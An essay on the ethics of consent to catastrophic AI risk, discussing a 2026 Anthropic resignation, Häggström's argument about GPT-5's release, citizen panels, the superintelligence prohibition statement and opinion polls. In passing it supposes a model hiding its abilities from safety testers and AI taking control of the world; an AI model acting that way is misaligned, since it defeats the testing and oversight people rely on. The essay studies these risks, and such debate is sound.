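# Consent to catastrophic AI risk, and whether a citizen panel can give it

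## Imposed risk, the kinds of consent, and citizen panels

A handful of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and some of their employees think it could kill everyone. Do those companies need permission from the people who would die? If they do, could anyone give it on behalf of eight billion others? Moral philosophers have argued about versions of these questions for decades, mostly about power stations and chemical plants. The questions about AI reached the general public in September 2026.

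On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. He had previously worked at its rival OpenAI, and he specialized in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at almost everything.) Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that he reached more than 100 million people overnight. In Axios's *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had spent only four months at Anthropic and had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared what the pressure to race would do later.

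The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, carried more weight. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He also called the risk from existing models "low", according to GDN Online, and did not explain how AI would kill everyone. His estimate is therefore a personal forecast about systems that nobody has built.

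Other staff had made related points. Samuel Marks, who runs another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that concern about extinction rises with seniority. He thought the companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Nolan notes that in July more than 1,300 employees at frontier companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules. On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) set that remark beside an essay from a day earlier, in which Amodei argued for pacing the technology and said that this does not mean halting training.

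Many people reject the forecast. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, dismissed talk of the end of the world as a fantasy that distracts from present harms, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) he still credited Coxon with showing how people inside the companies think. The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent at all. He attributes the real danger to a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run unsupervised for days. Yet in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport, 2026), he is angrier than most people who accept the forecast, because he judges the companies by what their own staff say they believe. Someone who pulls the trigger of a gun they believe may be loaded does wrong even if it turns out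 to be empty. Experts' estimates of the danger vary widely, but the moral question can be addressed before they agree.

Coxon put that question in terms of who decides. The final stretch towards superintelligence, he wrote, "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (an office messaging service). Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reads him as saying that private companies should not make this decision alone. That leaves open who else should decide. It could be a government, voters collectively, or every person on Earth separately. A more basic question is whether anyone may run such a risk without the permission of the people exposed to it.

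### Imposed and chosen risk

Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm through one's own actions. A climber chooses to risk her own safety, but if she kicks stones onto the path below, she imposes a risk on the walkers. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, draws a similar distinction between individual risks, such as eating a lot of saturated fat, and societal risks, such as living near a liquefied natural gas plant. People tend to choose individual risks and to have societal risks imposed on them. The difference is one of degree, since some people who live near the plant moved there knowing about it, perhaps because the houses were cheap, and some people who eat badly can afford little else.

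Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares Hubinger's number to an imagined warning from Boeing's head of safety, who tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing does not know how to make it safe. Almost nobody would accept that from an aircraft maker. If anything, the comparison favors the AI companies, because a passenger who hears the warning can stay off the plane. Nobody can opt out of an extinction-level risk, meaning a chance that an action kills all or nearly all humans. Even people who have never used a computer bear it.

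A rule that nobody may impose any risk on others without their permission would prohibit almost every activity. Driving to work puts pedestrians in slight danger, as does lighting a wood stove or keeping a large dog, and any exposed person could stop these activities by refusing consent. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis, and because of it, anyone who cares about consent has to say which risks require it. The obvious alternative, allowing a risk whenever its total benefits exceed its total harms, lets a large gain for some people justify the deaths of others. That objection is what made consent attractive in the first place.

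Societies deal with the problem for small risks partly by making people compensate those they harm. A driver carries insurance, and a pedestrian he injures can sue. Extinction would leave no one to compensate and no court to order compensation, so whatever justifies the risk has to be in place before anyone takes it.

Who imposes the risk is also less clear than it looks. Hubinger's estimate covers AI as a whole, while Anthropic is responsible only for the risk its own work adds. According to Coxon, people at Anthropic believe that no rival would act as responsibly, so they should try to build advanced AI first. If they are right, their work might lower the total risk, and they could say they are protecting people from a risk that others impose. Otherwise, Anthropic is one more competitor making everybody hurry. Nobody outside the companies has agreed to let them decide whether this belief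 is correct.

### What consent does

In ordinary morality, consent can turn a wrong into a permitted act. Suppose a driver with worn brakes has to cross a mountain pass, and a neighbour wants a lift. If he hides the state of the brakes, he wrongs her, even if they both arrive safely. If he tells her and she gets in anyway, though she could easily stay at home, she has no complaint against him for taking her. The brakes are just as worn, but she has given up her claim against him not to be put in that danger.

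The neighbour's permission covers only the risk to herself, not the risk to a cyclist coming the other way, who has agreed to nothing. Even between the two people in the car, consent may not always settle the matter. Hansson (2013), in *Risk*, lists among the field's open questions whether an exposed person's consent justifies imposing a risk. Courts in many countries refuse to accept a victim's agreement as a defence to serious injury. Most people also think an ambulance driver may endanger other road users a little without asking them.

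"Consent" also covers several different things, which the mountain road helps to tell apart.

*Actual consent* is permission that a person gives, by word or sign, and could have withheld. The neighbour gives it when she says yes, unless the driver meant to take her over the pass whatever she answered.

*Informed consent* is actual consent that a competent person gives voluntarily, understanding the relevant risks and alternatives. It is the standard in medicine for surgery and for research on human subjects. The person doesn't need to understand every technical detail. Someone deciding whether to ride in a car with bad brakes needs some idea of how likely the brakes are to fail, and she needs to know that she could take a bus in the morning instead, but she doesn't need to know how a brake cylinder works.

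*Tacit consent* is permission inferred from what a person does or fails to do, without an express statement. The neighbour might look at the brakes, shrug and climb in. This counts as consent only if the act signals acceptance and she had a reasonable alternative. Somebody who lives halfway up the pass has no other road, so her driving on it every day is little evidence of what she accepts.

*Hypothetical consent* is permission a person would give under stated conditions, though nobody has asked. For example, a driver finds a hiker unconscious in the snow and takes him along, since the hiker would surely agree if he could. Anyone who relies on this kind of consent has to specify which facts the imagined hiker knows, because a hiker who knew that a safer car was ten minutes behind might well refuse. They also have to explain why an answer he never gave should count at all.

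*Proxy consent* is permission that one person or body gives on behalf of others, as when a father accepts the risk of a car journey for his small child. It raises the questions of what gives the proxy this authority and whether the proxy should go by what the others want or by what is good for them. The first question hardly arises for a parent, but it is the main difficulty when the proxy is a company, a parliament or a hundred strangers.

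*Community consent* is permission that a group gives through its own procedures, without each member giving it. The village at the foot of the pass might vote at a meeting to let cars with bad brakes through. This raises the questions of who belongs to the village, and what the vote means for a resident who voted against it or a cyclist from the next valley who had no vote.

One act can fall under several of these headings, and defenders of a risky project sometimes shift from one to another. An argument that people would agree if they understood the benefits (hypothetical consent) can sound like a claim that they have agreed, which requires evidence that someone asked them.

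### How a citizen panel works

Asking everyone is slow and perhaps impossible, but a smaller group can be chosen by sortition. Sortition is selection by lottery, usually adjusted so that the group matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region. A citizen panel is a group of lay people, chosen this way, who hear evidence, deliberate and reach conclusions. Larger panels are called citizens' assemblies. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, counted almost 600 assemblies for public decisions by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes them. Their subjects included abortion, drug policy, climate change and town planning.

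A typical panel begins with letters to a large random sample of households. Most people ignore them, and those who accept differ from those who don't, so the organisers run a second lottery among the volunteers, using quotas. Suppose they write to 10,000 households and 500 people accept, 300 of them graduates, in a country where 35% of adults are graduates. For a panel of 100, the organisers reserve 35 seats for graduates and 65 for non-graduates. Each graduate volunteer then has about a 12% chance of a seat (35 in 300), and each non-graduate about a 33% chance (65 in 200). The panel now matches the country's share of graduates, and other quotas can match it on age or region. Quotas can't correct for traits that nobody measured, and the households that didn't answer the letter may be busier or more suspicious of official exercises than those that did.

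Members are usually paid for their time, since otherwise people who cannot afford to give up several weekends would drop out. They hear from specialists and from advocates on different sides, and can question them. The choice of speakers matters a great deal, as does the framing of the question. A panel that must advise on how to build a technology safely, for example, may never get to discuss whether to build it. After the hearings, members talk in small groups, generally with a facilitator who keeps confident members from dominating quieter ones, and they draft recommendations together. Finally they vote, sometimes by simple majority and sometimes with a higher threshold. The result goes to whoever commissioned the panel, usually a government or a parliament, which in most cases may ignore it.

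DemocracyNext thinks AI is well suited to citizen panels. It argues that AI affects everyone but nobody can take part in every decision, and that a lottery lets people take turns deciding. It also suggests that deliberation might slow things down just enough for decisions to gain legitimacy and take account of safety. It bases its case on legitimacy and an informed public will, which are different from consent.

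### Consent, legitimacy and evidence

A panel's approval might supply consent, democratic legitimacy, or evidence about what people want. If it supplies consent, the people exposed to the risk no longer have grounds to complain about being exposed. If it supplies democratic legitimacy, the decision binds even the people who oppose it, because a fair and authorised procedure produced it. If it supplies evidence, another decision-maker can use it.

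Consent, democratic legitimacy and evidence can each exist without the others. A patient who agrees to an operation gives consent without any democratic process. A tax can be legitimate even if thousands of the people who pay it would refuse if they could. An opinion poll is evidence, but its respondents haven't authorised anything. The three are easiest to tell apart by the effect of a single refusal. If a project needs each person's consent, one refusal stops it from exposing that person, and if the risk falls on everybody at once, the whole project must stop. In a legitimate vote, the person who refuses has lost and must put up with the result until the next vote. In a body of evidence, a refusal is one more observation.

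Suppose a panel of 100 people, chosen by lottery, hears the case for and against a frontier AI project and approves it by 80 votes to 20. If the vote is treated as consent, then among the panelists it permits exposing only the 80 who voted yes to the project's risks. It permits exposing people outside the panel only if something authorized the panel to consent for them. Selection by lottery alone does not obviously do that, because a panel can resemble those people without having the authority to decide for them.

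The vote's democratic legitimacy depends on who set up the panel and on what terms. If a parliament created the panel by law and agreed to be bound by its vote, an approval has some of the parliament's own legitimacy, at least within that country. If a company convened the same 100 people, their approval would have much less.

As evidence, the vote suggests that about 80% of the population would approve after the same hearings. A true random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight points either way, and the volunteers' self-selection adds an error that is harder to calculate. The actual public has not heard the speakers, so a poll would better show what people think today.

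A panel's power to refuse affects the three differently. If the project would have gone ahead even after a vote of 80 to 20 against it, the members could not have withheld permission, so by the definition of actual consent they did not consent, even for themselves. Their vote could still be good evidence.

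## Consent from everyone: the release of GPT-5

A year before Coxon resigned, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) asked in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* whether an AI company needs permission to endanger everyone. His example was OpenAI's decision to release its model GPT-5. He dated the paper 6 August 2025, the day before the release.

### A taxi and a lifting bridge

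Häggström begins with a hypothetical taxi ride. A passenger is sitting in the back with her two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed by the delay, asks whether they should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to say no. Accepting a 1% chance of death to save five minutes makes sense only for someone who values the rest of her life at 500 minutes or less, a little over eight hours.

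He thinks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, faced a similar choice when deciding whether to release GPT-5. Altman had to weigh the benefit of giving millions of customers a useful product against some chance that the model would be able and inclined to take control of the world, perhaps killing everyone. As in the taxi case, the possible harm is vastly larger than the intended benefit.

Häggström also lists three differences. The passenger knows the probability of a crash, while nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model. The stakes are much higher with the model, which might do far more good than saving five minutes but endangers eight billion people instead of four. Finally, the driver asks his passengers, whereas Altman had asked very few, if any, of the people he might be endangering. Häggström believes that all three give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

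Häggström is surely right that OpenAI failed to ask for consent. It is less clear that the higher stakes count against the release, because the benefits grow along with the harms. The lack of a figure for the risk counts against it only if OpenAI has to show that the risk is small, since the true figure could be a thousand times lower than the taxi's. Häggström does put that burden on developers, and he doubts that their safety tests can meet it. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will encounter, a clever model might hide its abilities, and testers have to use the model before anyone knows that using it is safe. He recalls that OpenAI, in its report on GPT-4, judged the model "probably not yet capable" of spreading and gathering resources by itself, and called for further research. The first nuclear test went ahead in July 1945 even though Manhattan Project physicists had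 offered similarly incomplete reassurance that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

Suppose that two of the passengers want to jump and the third refuses. The driver can't jump without her, so he has to wait for the bridge even though she is outnumbered. The same reasoning applied to GPT-5 would require actual consent from every person alive, and any one of them could veto the project.

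### A right against risk

Such a demand usually rests on a right not to be put at risk. Smith (2024) writes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers accept this right as well as the right not to be harmed, but run into well-known puzzles when they try to say exactly what the right against risk forbids.

Robert Nozick set out the main puzzle in the chapter on risk in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He pictured rights as a boundary around each person, which others may not cross without permission. Breaking someone's arm crosses it, but Nozick asked how small the chance of harm must be before a merely risky act, such as driving past someone, stops violating a right. He considered multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity and setting a limit on the result, so that worse harms have a lower permitted probability. But traditional theories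 of natural rights hold that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. If the limit is the loss of a pin, and death is a billion times worse, then a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone reaches the limit. A Stockholm University project on rights and risk credits Nozick as the first to discuss risk within theories of moral rights, and quotes his admission that risky acts "pose serious problems" for a natural-rights position. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* reports that no one has since found a credible way to derive a limit, and calls it implausible to set one without considering the act's benefits.

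Judith Jarvis Thomson, another theorist of rights, distinguished a claim against all risks of harm from a claim against high risks only. The narrower claim permits ordinary activities, but it would also let a company run a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people without infringing anyone's claim, because that chance is not high. Häggström calculates that such a release would kill 8,000 people on average, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He takes this figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Counting future generations would raise the average to ten billion deaths, on a conservative estimate of how many people might yet live, but he regards that as a detour when the people already alive are in danger.

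### Paralysis and the veto

The broader claim, a right against all risks, faces the problem of paralysis because it covers every airliner that might crash into a town and every chemical plant that might poison its neighbours. Steigleder observes in *Risk and Rights* that such a right would require drastic restrictions on freedom and fundamental changes to society. He adds that an ethics of rights can't treat these risks as generally unobjectionable either, so its defenders have to work out which ones the right excludes.

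A very large population will almost never agree unanimously, simply because of its size. If one person in a million would refuse a project, a village of 500 would almost certainly agree to it unanimously, but in a world of eight billion about 8,000 people would refuse.

Häggström accepts this objection to individual vetoes and draws on Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk. In 2006 Hansson criticised attempts to extend informed consent from medicine to engineering and business. A surgeon knows whose consent she needs, but the builders of a chemical plant cannot say precisely whom it will affect. Even if they could, informed consent would give each of those people a veto, which Hansson thought unrealistic for an engineering project. If the group decided collectively instead, without individual vetoes, those who objected could not opt out, and Hansson denied that this would be informed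 consent.

He gave most weight to the point that a request for consent offers the public a finished proposal to accept or reject, when people ought to take part in the whole decision, including the search for alternatives. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, explains that this matters more for technology than for medicine because patients seldom dispute the aim of curing them, while people often dispute what a technology is for. Some opponents of third-generation mobile phone masts, for example, said that the old network handled messages well enough and the new masts served only luxury. Asveld recommends a procedure that is more extensive than the medical one but gives each individual less power to decide the outcome. A yes-or-no question about GPT-5 would likewise have given the public no say in whether OpenAI should have built something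 else.

Hansson's problem of deciding who belongs to the affected group largely disappears when the risk is extinction, because everyone alive is exposed, although people not yet born cannot be asked. The veto remains a problem. Hansson allowed that informed consent might work between a company and its individual customers or employees. Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016), in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, apply that idea to engineered nanomaterials, whose health effects are uncertain. They warn that a worker's dependence on her employer can make her agreement less than voluntary. Even a fully voluntary agreement between OpenAI and a customer would cover only that customer.

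Hansson had already proposed a different test in 2003. Everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override this right if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic can pass this test. A pedestrian faces some danger from delivery vans, but the vans supply the shops where she gets her food, and on other days she may be the one driving. The release of GPT-5 fits the test less well. OpenAI exposes a farmer in Malawi to whatever risk its models carry, but he exposes OpenAI to nothing comparable and may never use the product. A defender could reply that advanced AI will eventually benefit him too, for instance through better medicine. Häggström later took up this kind of argument in a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. But someone other than the farmer is still judging what is to his advantage.

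### Geoengineering

Häggström thinks the closest parallel in the literature is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody could opt out of the effects, which would reach future generations. In *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016), Wong asks which kind of consent could make such a decision legitimate, and finds serious problems with each of the three he considers.

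Explicit consent is actual consent that informed people give in advance. It is practically impossible to collect from everyone, and it is doubtful whether people who can't escape the result give it voluntarily. Wong's second model is implied consent, a form of tacit consent. It treats people as agreeing to a new risk because they have accepted a similar one elsewhere, for example by using a technology that is about equally dangerous. That requires an objective measure of how dangerous the two technologies are, which isn't available when the probabilities are unknown. It also leaves the decision to the experts who compare them. Hypothetical consent avoids the practical difficulties because it depends only on what people would accept under specified conditions. But since no one has agreed to anything, its authority has to come from the values built into those conditions. People with different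 ideas of a good society may reject those values, and if they accept them, one could appeal to the values directly without the imagined consent.

Wong argues that critics who call geoengineering undemocratic because people can't decide on it directly have assumed one view of democracy, in which those affected take part in the decision themselves. Someone who prefers representative government may think it enough that people would accept the institutions that decide, so Wong does not conclude that geoengineering is illegitimate. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only explicit consent can make a decision legitimate, but a weaker one to the passenger who refuses to jump the bridge. Wong distinguishes the legitimacy of a decision from the moral justification owed to each person it puts at risk, and he concentrates on legitimacy. The passenger objects to the risk to her life, and her objection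 would stand even if the driver had been properly elected.

### The Faust parameter

If people cannot veto a risk, someone has to decide how much is too much. Häggström would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing him, or to a GPT-5 with the same chance of ending civilisation. He supposes that crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. The limit must therefore be higher than 10⁻³⁰.

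In his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson named this kind of limit the "Faust parameter", after the scholar who sells his soul for knowledge. He defined it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and said his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the extinction probability above which a person would want AI development to stop. Someone who would accept Aaronson's bargain at 2% could still refuse the same odds for GPT-5, which offers much less.

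Some readers took the 2% as Aaronson's estimate of the danger. He corrected them about two weeks later in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, although his estimate was about the same. He put the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2%. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, so he favoured going ahead with extreme caution. By September 2026 he was far more alarmed. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known prophet of AI catastrophe, had been right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes and that he, Aaronson, had been wrong. His greater alarm does not necessarily mean that he changed how much risk he would accept.

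Häggström keeps his own parameter to himself, saying only that it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current danger, which he puts in double-digit percentages. His main warning is about applying the figure to one release at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 as well, and for each new Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek model. Suppose the risks are independent. Humanity then has a 98% chance of surviving each release, and its chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times:

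- after 1 release, 98%
- after 10 releases, about 82%
- after 35 releases, about 49%

After 35 releases, extinction is more likely than survival, even though every decision stayed within the limit. To keep the total risk at 2% over those 35 releases, each one could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the 2% reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether models of this general type ever turn on people, then surviving the early releases is evidence that the later ones are safe too. In the extreme case, the total risk stays at 2% however many models the companies release. Assuming independence could also understate the risk, because each model is usually more capable than the last and the safety of GPT-5 is weak evidence that a much stronger successor is safe. Either way, the limit has to apply to the whole series of releases, which no single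 company controls. Consent to one release also doesn't cover the later ones, just as a patient who accepts a 2% risk of dying in one operation has not agreed to 34 more.

It is also unclear whose parameter should count. Aaronson named a figure for himself, but a release exposes everyone, including people whose figure is zero. If the lowest figure counts, any one person could again veto a release. Using the median would let half the population expose the other half to more risk than they accept.

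### Whether extinction is a special case

The paralysis objection relies on ordinary risks being common. A veto that covered only extinction-level risks would have allowed cars, airliners, chemical works and nearly all the inventions that made the modern world rich. Häggström's fear that progress would halt applies to a veto over every project that affects many people, whereas this narrower veto would stop very few projects.

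People can also reasonably demand more reassurance when the stakes are large. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) imagines carefully checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can sensibly refuse and go back to considering the probability that it is loaded. People who distrust an expert's assurance that a model is safe are doing something similar, and Hansson denies that being rational requires them to regard experts as infallible.

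Smith suggests that risks may also differ in how normal the harm would be. He thinks the puzzles about a right against risk come partly from treating risk only as probability. When a careful driver hits someone, there is usually a special explanation, such as a burst tyre or a patch of ice. If a company built a superintelligence with no plan for controlling it, losing control might need no such explanation. That would make the risk more like the taxi's jump than ordinary traffic, whatever its probability. This objection is stronger against a future superintelligence than against GPT-5.

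Still, the size of the harm can't justify a universal veto by itself. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, and the only way to deflect it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing the same. One person's refusal would leave everyone else facing a hundred times the risk. The veto is absurd here, even though extinction is at stake, because stopping the project is so dangerous, whereas the taxi driver loses only five minutes by stopping.

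Delaying GPT-5 would have been more like the taxi, because customers would have kept using the older models and any benefits would have come later. AI development as a whole is harder to classify. If Aaronson was right in 2023 that AI was at least as likely to save humanity as to destroy it, giving it up permanently would carry a serious risk of its own. So a veto is less absurd when it blocks a single release than when it blocks the whole technology, and less absurd when it leads to a pause than to a permanent ban.

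Requiring everyone's consent would be a crude rule even for a single release. Among eight billion people, some would refuse whatever the evidence showed, and others would refuse until they were paid. A veto that someone is certain to use amounts to a prohibition, and its supporters might do better to argue for a prohibition openly. Häggström in effect does this when he concludes that building ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees of safety is morally impermissible. His argument rests on the size of the risk and the failure to show that it is small, so it would hold even if most people had consented.

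### From everyone to the electorate

Häggström starts from the thought that it would be immoral for Altman to risk his life without his informed consent. He ends by accepting that informed consent, a medical concept, does not suit engineering on the scale of a whole society, and asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent". He thinks this would be needed even without a risk of extinction. If the companies' plans succeed, he expects them to upend every part of the labour market and transform society, and he thinks it unjust to do that to people without a clear democratic mandate.

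Governments already make similar decisions. MacLean (1986), in *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis*, asks how regulatory agencies, which set acceptable levels of risk for whole countries, can appeal to the consent of the governed when opinions are divided. Häggström's answer for AI is elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it, but in August 2025 he saw neither such campaigns nor such voters.

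The third passenger's refusal was decisive, but under this approach a voter on the losing side is still exposed to the risk. Moving from individuals to electorates also brings back Hansson's question of who belongs to the group. Häggström wants strict regulation in the United States first, because the leading companies are there, and binding international agreements soon afterwards. Until those agreements exist, an American election could authorise a release that endangers everyone in Nigeria, where nobody would have had a vote.

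## Consent by majority or by government: the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

Häggström wanted democratic consent to advanced AI but saw no election that could provide it. On 22 October 2025, eleven weeks after the date on his paper, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the project has "strong public buy-in".

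The Statement's signatories agree on little else. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry. The Statement's website shows 71,390 signatures, fewer than one for every 100,000 people worldwide, and 5,000 of them come from a parallel petition.

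One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the first condition better than the second. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, a public that feared for its jobs could keep the prohibition in place. The Statement also reverses the usual default, which is that a company may build what it likes until a legislature stops it. Under the Statement, nobody could build superintelligence until the public agreed, so the prohibition would stand while the public was undecided. Consent has the same default, since a surgeon can't operate on a patient who hasn't decided.

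### What would count as buy-in

The Statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in". The phrase could mean a majority in an opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament, and the public could be American or global. The closest thing to a definition comes from a survey the institute released with the Statement. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It first told them that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

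Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) classifies 16% of respondents as "bought in" because they wanted superhuman AI developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. It classifies 64% as "not bought in" because they wanted it never developed, or developed only once it was confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. It classifies another 16% as ambiguous.

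Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the poll showed that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure includes everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible", even people who were content with normal business development. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, said that the developers had never asked humanity whether this was OK, and that "we did", although the institute had polled 2,000 Americans.

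This measure of buy-in also differs from what the Statement requires. It records support for development under present conditions, but the Statement's second condition matters only once scientists agree that development is safe. The 64% who did not support development include 30% who said "never" and about 34% who were waiting for safety. If scientists reached that consensus and everyone in the second group then changed their minds, up to two-thirds of Americans might accept superintelligence. The 30% who said "never", roughly 80 million adults, would still be opposed.

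### What people tell pollsters

Public concern was widespread in 2026 too, although the results depend heavily on the question. Several American polls bear on it:

- In June, 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).
- Between 24 and 28 September, the AP-NORC polling centre interviewed 2,140 adults. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the US, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it too slow.
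- In late September, 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the pollsters defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, adds that 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over it.
- On 30 September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share of adults who were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival at 73%.

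Quinnipiac also offered people four options for the pace of development. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. A year earlier, 64% of the Future of Life Institute's respondents had supported an immediate pause until developers proved the technology safe. Opinion may have shifted in between, but Quinnipiac's respondents also had less reason to choose a stop because they could choose a slowdown instead.

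Answers can differ even within one survey. The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025 covered 933 Australians. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expected AI to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation, where a passenger's risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight. It also reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. But only half of the respondents refused to accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. Some of the others may have been unsure, but many who wanted aviation standards were apparently open to a risk 300,000 times greater than that of a flight. Their answers may still be consistent, because the aviation question mentioned no benefits,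 and a person who hears "AI systems" may think of a chatbot or a medical scanner.

In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that survey results depend on wording, sampling and timing, and that surveys are a limited way for people to participate in decisions. Most of the research they reviewed comes from North America and Europe. People in China and India are often more optimistic about AI, so American polls should not be taken to represent world opinion.

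Better polls would solve some of these problems, but a favourable answer would still not be consent. The companies will carry on whatever a respondent says, so she can't withhold anything. She is also giving an opinion about policy, which may differ from what she would accept for herself. For example, she might want American companies to build superintelligence because she expects China to build it otherwise, and still resent the danger to her children. And she doesn't know what she would be agreeing to, because the pollster describes a type of technology but doesn't specify a system, a safety plan or an estimate of the risk.

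Opposing superintelligence in a poll isn't quite the same as refusing the risk of extinction. Someone who opposes it because she fears unemployment hasn't said whether she would accept that risk if her job were secure. But consent can be missing even when nobody has refused. If the companies need permission, they lack it both from people who told a pollster "never" and from the billions who haven't been polled. The polls are useful as evidence that many people would refuse if given the chance.

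More information might change people's answers, though it isn't obvious in which direction. In the 2025 survey, only 13% of the people who scored highest on a quiz about current AI capabilities were bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 23% of those who scored lowest. But people who were bought in were unusually likely to describe their own knowledge as advanced or expert.

### Whether a majority may decide for everyone

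If the whole world voted after a fair and well-informed campaign, and 60% accepted an extinction-level risk in return for the benefits they expected, 3.2 billion of the world's eight billion people would face that risk against their will. If the chance of extinction were 10%, which is below Hubinger's estimate, the expected number of deaths among the unwilling alone would be 320 million. A higher threshold would reduce the number of unwilling people, but there would still be 800 million of them at 90% acceptance and 80 million at 99%.

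In the example everybody gets a vote, but about three in ten people alive are children. If only adults voted and 60% of them said yes, about 42% of humanity would have accepted the risk.

The case for letting the 60% decide starts from equality. If 3.2 billion people can block what 4.8 billion want, each opponent has more influence than each supporter. The supporters also have a lot at stake, particularly those who hope AI will cure their disease. No one can build superintelligence for the 60% without affecting the rest, so some procedure has to settle the matter for everyone. The alternatives (unanimity, a council of experts, the companies themselves) give a smaller group power over a larger one.

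This argument has a mathematical version. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only procedure for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The procedure must give a result, which can be a tie, for every possible set of votes. It must treat all voters alike, so that swapping two people's ballots changes nothing. It must treat both options alike. Finally, if an option is tied or ahead and one voter moves towards it, that option must win.

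A believer in consent will reject the theorem's condition that both options be treated alike. She thinks building superintelligence needs more support than leaving it unbuilt, because only building it may kill people who never agreed to the danger. The Statement favours one option in the same way. Someone who expects AI to save many lives will answer that delay also kills people. The theorem can't settle this disagreement, because it assumes the options deserve equal treatment.

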